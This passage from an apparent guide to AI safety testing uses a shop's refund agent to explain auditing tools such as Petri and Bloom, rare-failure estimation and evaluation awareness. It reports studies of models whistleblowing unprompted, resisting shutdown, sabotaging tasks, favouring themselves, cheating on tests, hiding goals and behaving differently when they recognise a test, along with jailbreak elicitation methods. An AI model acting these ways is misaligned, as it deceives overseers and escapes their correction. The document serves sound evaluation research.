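The search can also vary tool replies, because a model can simulate the tool. This avoids having to build the tool, but a simulated payment system might confirm a payment and have no record of it a few turns later. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bloom* that simulated tools can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences. The shop already has a stand-in for its payment tool, so it could keep that, let the proposer set when the stand-in times out, and use the model only to write the customer, the policy document and the history.

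### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which says in plain language what to investigate. For the shop, it might be to find out whether the agent pays forbidden refunds when the payment tool is unreliable. An *auditor* model then makes a plan and plays everyone and everything except the model under test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can

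- write the target's system message and invent tools for it;
- send messages and make up the tools' replies;
- roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else;
- write the opening of the target's own reply, which is called *prefill*;
- end the conversation.

A judge model reads the finished transcript and scores it on many scales, such as deception and sycophancy. Researchers then read the most worrying transcripts.

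Rolling back lets the auditor search within a conversation. Suppose the refund agent says it will wait after a time-out with a patient customer. The auditor can replace the customer's last message with one from a customer who is about to board a plane. It doesn't have to replay the earlier turns, and since they are identical in both branches, any difference in the agent's behavior comes from the new message or from chance.

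Each rollback gives the agent another chance to fail, so repetition alone can produce a failure, as it may have done in PropensityBench. The shop should rerun the failed branch before deciding how serious the failure is. A failure that follows a prefill is weaker evidence, because the auditor wrote the beginning of the agent's decision.

Petri's search is automatic within a conversation. The auditor steers by its own reading of the target's replies, because the judge scores the conversation only after it ends. Researchers use the scores to decide what to change between rounds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how they draft rough seed instructions, try them on a few models (including older ones that misbehave more readily), read the transcripts and revise.

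Petri's first release came with 111 seed instructions and results for 14 models. Petri 2.0 has 181 seed instructions and makes the tests look less artificial. Each of two auditors ran every seed once, giving 362 conversations per model, and three judges scored every conversation.

Anthropic has published results on whistleblowing, which it had already seen in an earlier model. The auditor gave models a routine job at an invented company and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some models tried to report it without being asked. Anthropic then removed one element of the story at a time. Removing the model's permission to act on its own generally lowered the whistleblowing score most. For GPT-5, the score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Models sometimes tried to report even harmless acts, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. A fixed test containing only serious crimes couldn't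 have shown this, because every report would have looked like a response to real harm.

### Bloom

Petri helps researchers find a behaviour, and Bloom measures how often it occurs. The researcher supplies a description of one behaviour, with example transcripts if there are any, and Bloom works in four stages:

1. *Understanding.* A model works out what the description means and how the behaviour might appear.
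2. *Ideation.* A model writes the scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt and an environment.
3. *Rollout.* A model plays the user and the tools in every scenario, in parallel, and tries to bring the behaviour out.
4. *Judgment.* A judge scores each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and another model summarises the whole suite.

The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of runs that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured it for 16 models and four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage during a long task, resisting shutdown or replacement, and favouring itself when it should be a neutral judge. They did three suites of 100 runs for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 runs in all. The evaluations took only a few days to design and generate.

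The rates Anthropic published vary widely across behaviours for the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent for delusions and sabotage, 10 per cent for resisting shutdown and 43 per cent for favouring itself. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 2 per cent for delusions and between 42 and 74 per cent for the other three. The system prompt told the model to carry out the sabotage, so the sabotage figures show what a model can and will do when instructed. They do not measure whether it would do so unprompted.

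To check that Bloom detects real differences, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten odd behaviours, much as the shop could plant a failure in a copy of its agent. Bloom told the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the transcripts in the same order, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.47 for GPT-5. The team had refined the judge's instructions on Claude models, which probably raised those models' correlations. A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. A judge that scored every run two points too high would rank the runs in the same order but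 push some over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared low, medium and high scores separately, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the two ends of the scale.

Bloom adapts only within a run, where the model playing the user and tools reacts to what the target does. It can't roll back, and a failure in one scenario doesn't affect the others, so Bloom as a whole is a scenario generator rather than a search. The suite by Jia and colleagues is also a scenario generator. Experts wrote seven example scenarios for each type of risk, and a language model expanded them into 100 candidates. A newer version of Bloom, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, writes seed instructions and passes them to Petri's auditor. This allows more adaptation within each conversation, but Bloom still writes the scenarios before any of them runs.

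The elicitation rate also depends on which model plays the user. One planted behaviour raised the average score by only about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, but by about 6 points when other models did. A researcher who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was almost absent.

### Learning from one run to the next

Other methods let a result influence later runs, in different ways:

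| Method | What a result can change | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom | the rest of the same conversation | 300 runs per model and behaviour |
| Petri | the rest of the same conversation, or an earlier turn | 362 conversations per model |
| Tree search over prompts | the next prompt setting | about 300 answers per traffic situation |
| Dialogues of adjustable difficulty | the difficulty and content of the next dialogue | 18 dialogues per agent |
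| Trained investigator | the proposer itself | many answers in training, then few per failure |

Chakraborty and colleagues use tree search to apply adaptive stress testing to prompts. They freeze the simulation at one moment in traffic and look for settings under which the model drives badly. The model answers five times under each new setting. One version rewards the search when a change makes the five answers disagree more, and another rewards it when the chosen actions do worse in the simulator. Like learnability, the first version can miss a dangerous mistake that the model makes every time, because the five answers then agree.

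A full tree covered nearly all of the 240 settings. Llama 3.2 3B gave more than two different actions in its five answers under about 60 per cent of them, and Qwen 3.0 8B did so under 24 per cent. A test with one fixed prompt would have covered only one setting. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran partial trees, which visited about 60 settings each, and concluded that these describe a model nearly as well as full trees. Across the models, 43 to 47 per cent of settings were unstable in the partial trees that rewarded disagreement, compared with 45 to 46 per cent in the full trees. But a random sample of 60 settings would also be expected to contain about 45 per cent unstable settings. On this measure, the search was little better than random selection at finding unstable settings, perhaps because they were so common that there was little room for improvement.

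Steering the search helps more when fixed tests seldom cause a failure. In *Adaptive Distraction*, a study of models answering questions, distracting text from fixed templates had limited effect on current models, but text found by tree search lowered their performance by more than 45 per cent on average across four benchmarks. The study measured correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

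Komoravolu and Mrini (2026), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, built a tester that prepares before it proposes anything. It reads the agent's code, questions the developer and looks up known problems with similar systems. From this it lists likely weaknesses, and tests each in three dialogues with different simulated users. The first has difficulty 5.5 out of 10. If the difficulty is d and the judge gives the agent a score of s out of 10, where higher is better, the second dialogue has difficulty

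d + 3 × (2σ((s − 5.5)/2) − 1),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A score of 8 raises the difficulty from 5.5 to about 7.2, and a score of 2 lowers it to about 3.4. Later rounds average over all the dialogues so far, giving most weight to scores near 5.5.

This rule steers the search toward the point where the agent begins to struggle. If the refund agent made a wrongful payment in the first dialogue, it would meet an easier customer in the second. That could show how little pressure causes the failure, but with only three dialogues, the search would have little chance of finding a worse failure.

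A full run of Komoravolu and Mrini's tester covered six weaknesses in 18 dialogues and took 20 to 30 minutes, whereas a round with ten professional annotators took ten days. They say the tester found more diverse and severe failures than the annotators did, but their detailed results only partly support this. It tested a travel-planning agent for five kinds of weakness that no annotator had mentioned. The agent coped well with four of them, scoring between 8.2 and 8.9 out of 10, but scored 5.8 on the fifth, unsafe or illegal requests. The tester made a clearer discovery with an agent that writes encyclopaedia articles, which scored 3.5 for handling contradictory demands. It missed problems of tone, which five annotators noticed in the travel agent and three in the writing agent.

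The tester found fewer weaknesses without the code and the web search, and the ones it found were more generic. This is another reason for the shop to trace a wrongful payment back through its own systems first.

A tester can also train the proposer. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an *investigator* that takes a response and writes a prompt likely to produce it. They first gave the target ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and taught the investigator to recover each prompt from the response. The investigator then wrote several prompts for the same response, and training favoured those that made the target more likely to give that response. On a subset of a standard list of harmful requests, the investigators succeeded every time against Llama 3.1 8B and 98 per cent of the time against Llama 3.3 70B.

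These investigators write one prompt and get one answer. Li and colleagues leave longer interactions with tools to future work. Training an investigator on the refund agent would take a great many complete runs, and almost none would contain a wrongful payment to learn from. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes the same difficulty with rare behaviours in chat models, where the investigator hardly ever earns a reward. The speaker's team replaced the reward with a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs, which changes more smoothly. The shop's scores for near-failures would serve the same purpose.

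### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

A search moves towards runs that score highly, including those the judge has scored too highly by mistake. Suppose 2 runs in 1,000 lead to a wrongful payment, and the judge flags both but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless runs. It will flag about 12 runs, 10 of them by mistake. A random sample of its verdicts would be about 99 per cent accurate, yet the search would keep all 12 runs and use most of its remaining runs to test variations of the 10 harmless ones.

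Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *WeirdChat*, when they searched six open-weight models for strange or harmful answers to single prompts. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. To fix such errors, a person labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model rewrote the judge's rules wherever the judge and the person disagreed. They repeated this until the labels consistently matched. The method works because the judge's errors are concentrated in the transcripts the search finds. A random sample, or even the 40 varied transcripts used for Bloom, might contain none of them.

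With the corrected judges, the search produced a catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian. In a far more serious case, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged a user with heavy medical bills to end his life. Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many new responses for each pattern, and found that some behaviours appeared in 1 per cent of responses and others appeared consistently. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models tested, which remains a concern. The human labels reduce the problem, but using a different judge for that model would have avoided it.

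The Agent-Testing Agent uses the same model to write each test and to judge it. Komoravolu and Mrini found this crucial because the judge needs information about the test's purpose, though they acknowledge that it makes the evaluation partly circular. Giving a separate judge a written statement of the purpose might provide that information without the circularity. A tester with several judges, like the three in Petri 2.0, could also use one to guide the search and reserve the others for checking what it finds.

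For the refund agent, a program can do most of the judging by comparing payments with the current policy, but a search can exploit gaps in a program too. For example, a forbidden refund isn't a safety failure if the simulated staff approved it, but a badly written checker might still count it as one. Rahn and colleagues deal with a similar problem by giving the lowest possible score to any prompt that directly asks for the bad behaviour. The shop could give the same score to any run in which staff approved the refund.

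### When the proposer repeats itself

Language models repeat ideas, so asking for more scenarios doesn't necessarily produce more variety. Bloom has a diversity setting to control this. At 0.2, a suite of 50 scenarios contains ten distinct ones with four variations of each, so for judging how widely a behaviour occurs, it is closer to a sample of 10 than of 50. Jia and colleagues filter out candidates that cluster around similar subjects or uses of tools, which can remove repetition but doesn't add ideas that the proposer didn't generate.

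Different proposers tend to produce different kinds of tests. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions, Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model, while GPT-5's were largely neutral. Using two unrelated proposers, as Petri 2.0 does with its auditors, is therefore an easy way to widen a search.

Training can make the narrowing worse. Some of the investigators that Li and colleagues trained learned mainly to tell the target to repeat the desired response. This works, but it reveals very little about the target. Their remedy was to train a series of investigators and penalise each one for prompts that earlier ones would have written. If x is the prompt and y the desired response, the reward becomes

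log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y),

where p is the probability that the target gives the response, q is the probability that the earlier investigators would have written that prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A request to repeat the response has a high q, so it loses much of its reward. The next investigator found another strategy, opening with a topic or summary that leads naturally to the response.

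Running separate searches can also help. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that tried to discover the hidden goal of a specially trained model. It succeeded 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Some of the gain probably came from making more attempts, since at least one of five independent agents would succeed about half the time.

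*NAAMSE* (2026), which evolves attacks on agents, compared three ways of choosing the next prompt over ten rounds. Changing earlier prompts without trying new ones left the search stuck on attacks that small changes couldn't improve. The full system explored until an attack scored above 80 out of 100, then refined that attack, and reached the maximum score in three rounds. The comparison used only one starting prompt and one random seed, so it is weak evidence that the full system works better in general.

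*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that language models that are good at improving solutions make frequent small gains while narrowing their search, and that novelty helps only when the search stays near solutions that already work well. Narrowing the search suits someone who wants one best answer, but a safety tester wants several different failures. The shop should therefore let the proposer refine a wrongful payment for a limited number of runs, record it, and start again somewhere else.

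## How can a failure search give a probability of failure?

Once a search has shown that the refund agent can make wrongful payments, the shop needs to know how often this will happen. The simplest method is to run the agent on a random sample of ordinary conversations and count the failures, but this takes a very large number of runs when failures are rare.

### What plain sampling can show

If an agent fails with probability ε in each run, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The minimum of 1/ε runs that Uesato and colleagues give is therefore generous to the agent, because one with a failure rate of exactly ε still has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1/ε runs without failing. To have 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs that chance to be 5 per cent or less. Solving (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about

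ε = 3/n.

A thousand clean runs thus rule out failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, and nothing lower.

The n in this formula has to count independent runs. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put agents in 40 scenarios where breaking a rule would help them meet a performance target, each with two versions of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs. With n = 80, the formula gives a limit of about 3.8 per cent. But the team counted the 40 scenarios instead of the runs, used a slightly stricter interval, and reported a limit of 8.81 per cent. That limit applies only to scenarios like these, and the team says the benchmark can't estimate how often incidents happen in real use.

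A count of zero failures also can't show whether a repair has worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid a security flaw when writing code that compares passwords or other secrets. The original and retrained models typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs each. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had made the flaw rarer.

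### Correcting for the search

A search finds failures sooner because it tries dangerous conditions more often than they occur. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Suppose the tester picks condition x with probability q(x), although it occurs in real use with probability p(x). Each failure under x then counts as p(x)/q(x) failures, and the estimated failure rate over n runs is

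(1/n) × the sum of c(xᵢ, zᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If the tester picks a condition a thousand times too often, that condition produces a thousand times too many failures, so each one is counted as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q(x), the tester's probability of picking condition x, is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

The shop estimates that roughly 1 in 10,000 conversations has the dangerous combination of three settings. If the refund agent makes a wrongful payment in half of those, its true failure rate is 5 in 100,000.

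Now suppose the shop does 200 test runs and gives each a 25 per cent chance of having the combination. About 50 runs will have it, and about 25 of them will end in a wrongful payment. The share of test runs that fail, 12.5 per cent, is 2,500 times the true rate. But each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.25 = 0.0004, so the estimate is

25 × 0.0004 / 200 = 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000. The number of failures will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so the relative error is about 19 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 570,000 runs to be as precise.

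The shop needs fresh runs for this. It can't reuse the runs from the search, because that would require dividing by q(x), the probability that the search proposes condition x, and q(x) isn't known when a language model proposes the conditions.

The reduction in runs applies only to the weakness that the search has found. The other 150 or so runs, on conditions without the combination, each have a weight of about 1.33. If one of them failed, it would add 0.67 percentage points to the estimate, more than 100 times the rest of the estimate. If none fails, the shop can conclude only that the agent's failure rate on those conditions is probably below 2 per cent. So the shop can say that the known weakness causes about 5 failures in 100,000 conversations, but it can't say that the agent's total failure rate is anywhere near that low. To show that all other failures together are no more common than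 this one, the shop would need about 60,000 runs without a failure, unless it had another way to rule them out.

The estimate also depends on p(x). Suppose the shop searched 50,000 past conversations and found the combination five times. A count of five has a relative error of about 45 per cent, much larger than the 19 per cent from testing, so reading more logs would improve the estimate more than running more tests.

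The same correction works for adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely path to a failure. The probability of a single path is not a failure rate, because many similar paths may lead to the same failure. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that readers can easily mistake this tiny number for evidence of very low risk. They instead draw new disturbances from a mixture of the original distribution and a copy of it centred on the failing path, then reweight the failures. They tried this on a simulated aircraft landing in gusty wind. The estimates tend to be too low because the new runs cluster around failures the search has already found, so they suggest adding an upper limit on the failure rate from plain sampling, even if the plain sample contains no failures.

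### Learning from weaker agents

The choice of q(x) determines how many runs the tester saves. For a given number of runs, the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x). A condition where the agent fails 1 per cent of the time should therefore get a tenth as many runs as an equally common one where it always fails, not a hundredth. The tester can't calculate this q(x) exactly without knowing f(x), and with f(x) known, the probability of failure could be calculated directly.

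A finished agent trained by reinforcement learning fails too rarely for a program to learn where it fails, and sometimes as many test runs as the agent had in training are not enough to expose a failure. Earlier versions of the same agent failed much more often, so Uesato and colleagues used the existing records of those failures to train a *failure predictor*. This neural network estimates how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition. The tester then runs the finished agent mostly from conditions where this estimate is high.

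They tested this on simulated driving and on controlling a simulated humanoid body. At the median, the predictor found a first failure 198 times faster than random testing in driving and 3,100 times faster with the humanoid. The gains in estimating the failure rate were much smaller, at 14 and 34 times. A likely reason is that finding a failure takes only one dangerous condition, while estimating the rate means covering all of them, including those the predictor has wrongly marked as safe.

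The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. If they don't, the predictor directs tests to the wrong conditions. Importance weights still keep the estimate right on average if every condition has some chance of being selected, but a small test will usually miss failures in the rarely selected conditions and underestimate the probability of failure.

For the shop, the weaker versions could be older or cheaper models running the same refund desk. They would probably share the weakness for outdated policies. But a weaker model might never discover the manual payment form, and its record would then make time-outs look harmless. In Wan and Wang's tests of image models, an order learned from other models' failures worked best, which is some evidence that failures carry over between models. The shop could check whether this holds for its current agent by using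 the weaker models' records to predict failures it already knows about.

Importance sampling over inputs also works for language models, at least small ones. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) searched for inputs that make a model produce a particular rare output. This gave better estimates of that output's probability than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both methods did better than plain sampling.

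### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A company may want to know how its model will behave over many more queries than it can test. Anthropic gives the example of a technique for getting round a model's safety training that fails thousands of times in testing but works after perhaps a million real attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such rare failures from a small test.

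They start with the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it repeatedly, which is f(x) in the notation used here. Let Q(n) be the level of f that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly what the most dangerous of n queries will reach. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that in many cases

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k).

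The team fits C and k to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extends the curve to larger n. For example, suppose Q is one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. The base-10 value of −log Q has dropped from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log Q by two thirds. The curve therefore forecasts a −log Q of 2.7 for 10,000 queries, which makes Q about 1 in 460, and 1.8 for 100,000 queries, which makes Q about 1 in 60.

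To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The figure across all test sizes was 72 per cent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method understated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

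Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because that takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 full answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. That is encouraging, but part of the improvement is probably because the probabilities were much higher, which leaves less room for an error of several orders of magnitude.

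The risk from many queries together can be high even if none of them is dangerous alone. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f(x₁)) × (1 − f(x₂)) × … × (1 − f(xₙ)),

so 100,000 queries that each fail once in 100,000 answers have a 63 per cent chance of producing a failure.

This kind of forecast would probably not work for the refund agent's hidden weakness. It relies on danger rising gradually, so that the worst queries in a small test are evidence about worse ones outside it. The refund agent is safe until three settings coincide, and then it fails half the time. A sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including that combination. Without it, f is zero for every conversation in the sample, so there is no curve to extrapolate.

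### Sampling from a less safe copy

Forecasting needs a value of f for each query, and a small f takes many runs to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to the model's answers instead of the queries. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity towards harmful answers, then sample from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the copy would. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

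The results also show that a single answer can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 per cent of them produced a harmful answer at least once.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get round the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million in the original wording and 19 per cent in the worst rewording. Picking the worst rewording exaggerates the typical effect, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to real use.

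Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the copy to produce the rare event, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. On GPT-2 Small, they estimated events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million using over 800 times less computation than plain sampling. Each event was the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in a short text, which is far simpler than a wrongful payment but allowed the estimates to be checked. Training also takes computation, which can outweigh the savings. For one sequence of words with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, the method used more than twice as much computation as plain sampling.

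An unsafe copy can fail often without failing in the same ways as the real model. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, the true failure rate was 1.2 in 10,000, but reweighting gave an estimate about 77 times too low. None of the faulty programs that the real model wrote appeared among the copy's failures. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights don't reveal this problem, since they can look perfectly stable when the sample is missing a whole type of failure.

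Reichherzer and colleagues therefore rely mainly on extrapolation. They measure how quickly the failure rate falls as the copy becomes more like the original, then extend that trend to the original. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, but one of the others was too low by a factor of about eight. All 41 estimates concerned short pieces of code from versions of one model.

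These methods need access to the model's weights or to its probabilities for every word, which the shop's supplier may not provide. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more of their runs to partly written answers that look likely to end in the rare event. They pick those answers using the model's internal activity, but the shop could use its tool logs instead, which would require no access to the model's internals. Whenever a test conversation reached a time-out, the shop could save that point, continue from it ten times, and count each continuation as a tenth of a conversation. This would produce failures more often without biasing the estimate.

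### When the mix of conversations is uncertain

All these estimates assume that the tester knows what situations the agent will face in use. Jones and colleagues, for instance, draw their test and deployment queries from the same source, and leave changes in users' behaviour to later work.

If p(x) is uncertain, the shop can report a range of failure rates instead of one. It can calculate every row below from the same 200 test runs, because only the weights change:

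| Situation | How often the three settings coincide | Wrongful payments per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Combination rarer than the shop thinks | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |
| Best estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| Combination more common than the shop thinks | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| Outage in which half of payments time out | 1 in 200 | 250 |

The last row shows how a weakness that looks negligible over a year could cost the shop a lot of money in an afternoon. The shop could use the table to decide when to suspend the agent's access to the manual form, for example once time-outs pass a certain level.

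Reweighting can't help with conditions that the test never included. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. That condition has no weight in a test based on this year's conversations, but every conversation in 2032 will meet it.

When an attacker chooses the condition, an average over ordinary customers no longer applies, and the probability of failure depends on which settings the attacker controls. A fraudster at the refund desk can press for speed but can't make the payment tool time out or change the policy document. At the shop's rates of 2 per cent for outdated policies and 1 per cent for time-outs, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000. If the fraudster waits for an outage, the 0.01 drops out and the chance rises to 1 in 100. If attempts made during outages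 are independent, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is 63 per cent.

The shop probably doesn't know how many of its customers are fraudsters, but it can show how the total depends on that number. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, do this for chat models by stating the probability of a safety violation for different shares of hostile users. If η is the share of refund conversations that come from fraudsters who wait for outages, the shop's failure rate is

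(1 − η) × 0.00005 + η × 0.01.

At one such conversation in 200, fraudsters would cause about as many wrongful payments as everyone else combined.

SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee that limits how far its estimate can rise above the true probability, but a safety tester would worry more about an estimate that is too low. Against a skilled attacker, the highest failure probability the shop has confirmed is only a minimum, because the attacker may find a worse condition than the search did.

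## Do failures found in a test carry over to real use?

The shop's estimate of 5 wrongful payments in 100,000 conversations assumes that the refund agent treats simulated customers the same way as real ones. The shop will waste money fixing a failure found by the search if that failure depends on something no real customer or tool would do. If the agent behaved well only because it recognised the test, the shop will deploy an unsafe agent. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

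One flaw in a simulation can cause either error. If the stand-in payment tool gives inconsistent replies, the agent might get confused and pay twice, or it might realise it is in a test. Before Anthropic changes its view of the risk because of a troubling transcript, it asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit.

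### What makes a test look artificial

Some clues come from careless simulation, such as contradictory tool replies, a user who behaves implausibly, or an obviously planted chance to do wrong. Anthropic calls these *environment-driven* and thinks testers can mostly avoid them. *Task-driven* clues are part of the scenario itself, such as unusual authority, access to secrets, or conflicting goals. Testers often can't remove these because they bring out the behaviour being tested.

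A third giveaway that a scenario is a test is that the agent has no acceptable way out. An employee with a stuck payment can nearly always ask somebody for help, so a test in which nobody ever answers poses a dilemma that is unfair and unlikely to arise in real use.

The three settings that trigger the refund agent's hidden weakness are all ordinary events in a shop. A tester could still make the test unrealistic by having the customer write flawless paragraphs about an urgent flight, or by naming the old document "outdated_policy".

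### What Petri 2.0 changed

Anthropic's auditing tool Petri uses an auditor model to simulate the users and tools, so such mistakes can easily occur. Version 2.0, released in January 2026, added two remedies. One is a *realism classifier*, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target model sees it and returns it for rewriting if it seems too implausible. The classifier has to allow the unusual elements that the scenario depends on, and Anthropic says it sometimes flags too much or too little.

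The team also rewrote the seed instructions by hand. Vague instructions had forced the auditor to invent details, often badly, so the team added background with specific, varied names and places. It removed explicit mentions of a lack of oversight and moved opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation, where they stood out less. It rebuilt a few scenarios from their premise.

The team tested both remedies on ten models and counted how often a model stated that it was in a test. These are the median relative drops for Claude models:

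| Remedy | Drop in stated awareness |
|---|---|
| Rewritten seed instructions | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If the two remedies worked independently, combining them would give a drop of about 51 per cent, so they seem to overlap only a little. But even with both remedies, a model that had voiced suspicion in 40 per cent of conversations would still do so in about 21 per cent.

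Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the team thought this was probably because some models had missed the opportunities, which now came later and among routine material, rather than because they had become safer. A tester who makes a test more realistic therefore needs to check that the agent still encounters the dangerous situation. For the refund agent, the log should show that it read the old policy and that the payment tool timed out.

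Anthropic had tuned both remedies to reduce how often a model says it is being tested, and had no firm evidence about their effect on unstated awareness. Igor Ivanov, who builds similar tests, reports that the remedies work well on stated awareness but less well when someone later asks a model whether a transcript came from a test.

### Building tests from real records

The most direct way to avoid invented details is to use real ones. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to identify the audit. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly. At 50 per cent, the judge does no better than guessing.

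They tried this on five scenarios in which a coding agent is told not to alter a test it cannot pass. The library raised the average win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, so the judge still spotted the audit about two times in three.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated at about the same rate in the more realistic audits. This is some evidence that crude simulation did not cause its cheating, though Kissane and colleagues caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test or in real use. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic version, but the error bars were large.

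Real materials helped much less when the story itself was the problem. In a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the library. Rewriting the story raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the library as well raised it only to 19.3 per cent.

Kissane and colleagues also had the judge compare real conversations with each other, and it tended to misclassify the harmful ones as tests. A low win rate can therefore mean that a condition is unusual rather than fake. The result also depends heavily on which real records the tester uses for comparison, and Kissane and colleagues drew theirs from two sets of only 25 to 30 transcripts.

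The shop has better material than most testers have, because it owns the logs of the job it is testing. It should include real transcripts from bad days, because any simulated outage will look fake if every real transcript comes from a quiet morning. It should also show the judge each pair in both orders, in case the judge favours one position, and read the judge's reasons, which may reveal a simple fault, such as a tool that always replies in exactly one second.

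Petri has also moved toward more realistic tests. Anthropic says version 3.0 separates the auditor from the target, so testers can adjust each separately. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, an add-on called Dish runs the target with its actual system prompt and surrounding software. For the shop, that would mean testing the agent inside its own refund system and simulating only the customer and the money.

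### How often do agents recognise a test?

Testers can look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes, its answers when asked, or its internal activity, but each method can miss it.

Counting statements of suspicion is easy, but it misses awareness that a model doesn't express, and it requires access to the model's reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which measured how changes in the environment affect stated awareness, had to leave out models whose reasoning wasn't consistently readable. Asking a model afterwards doesn't require that access, but, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while it was working.

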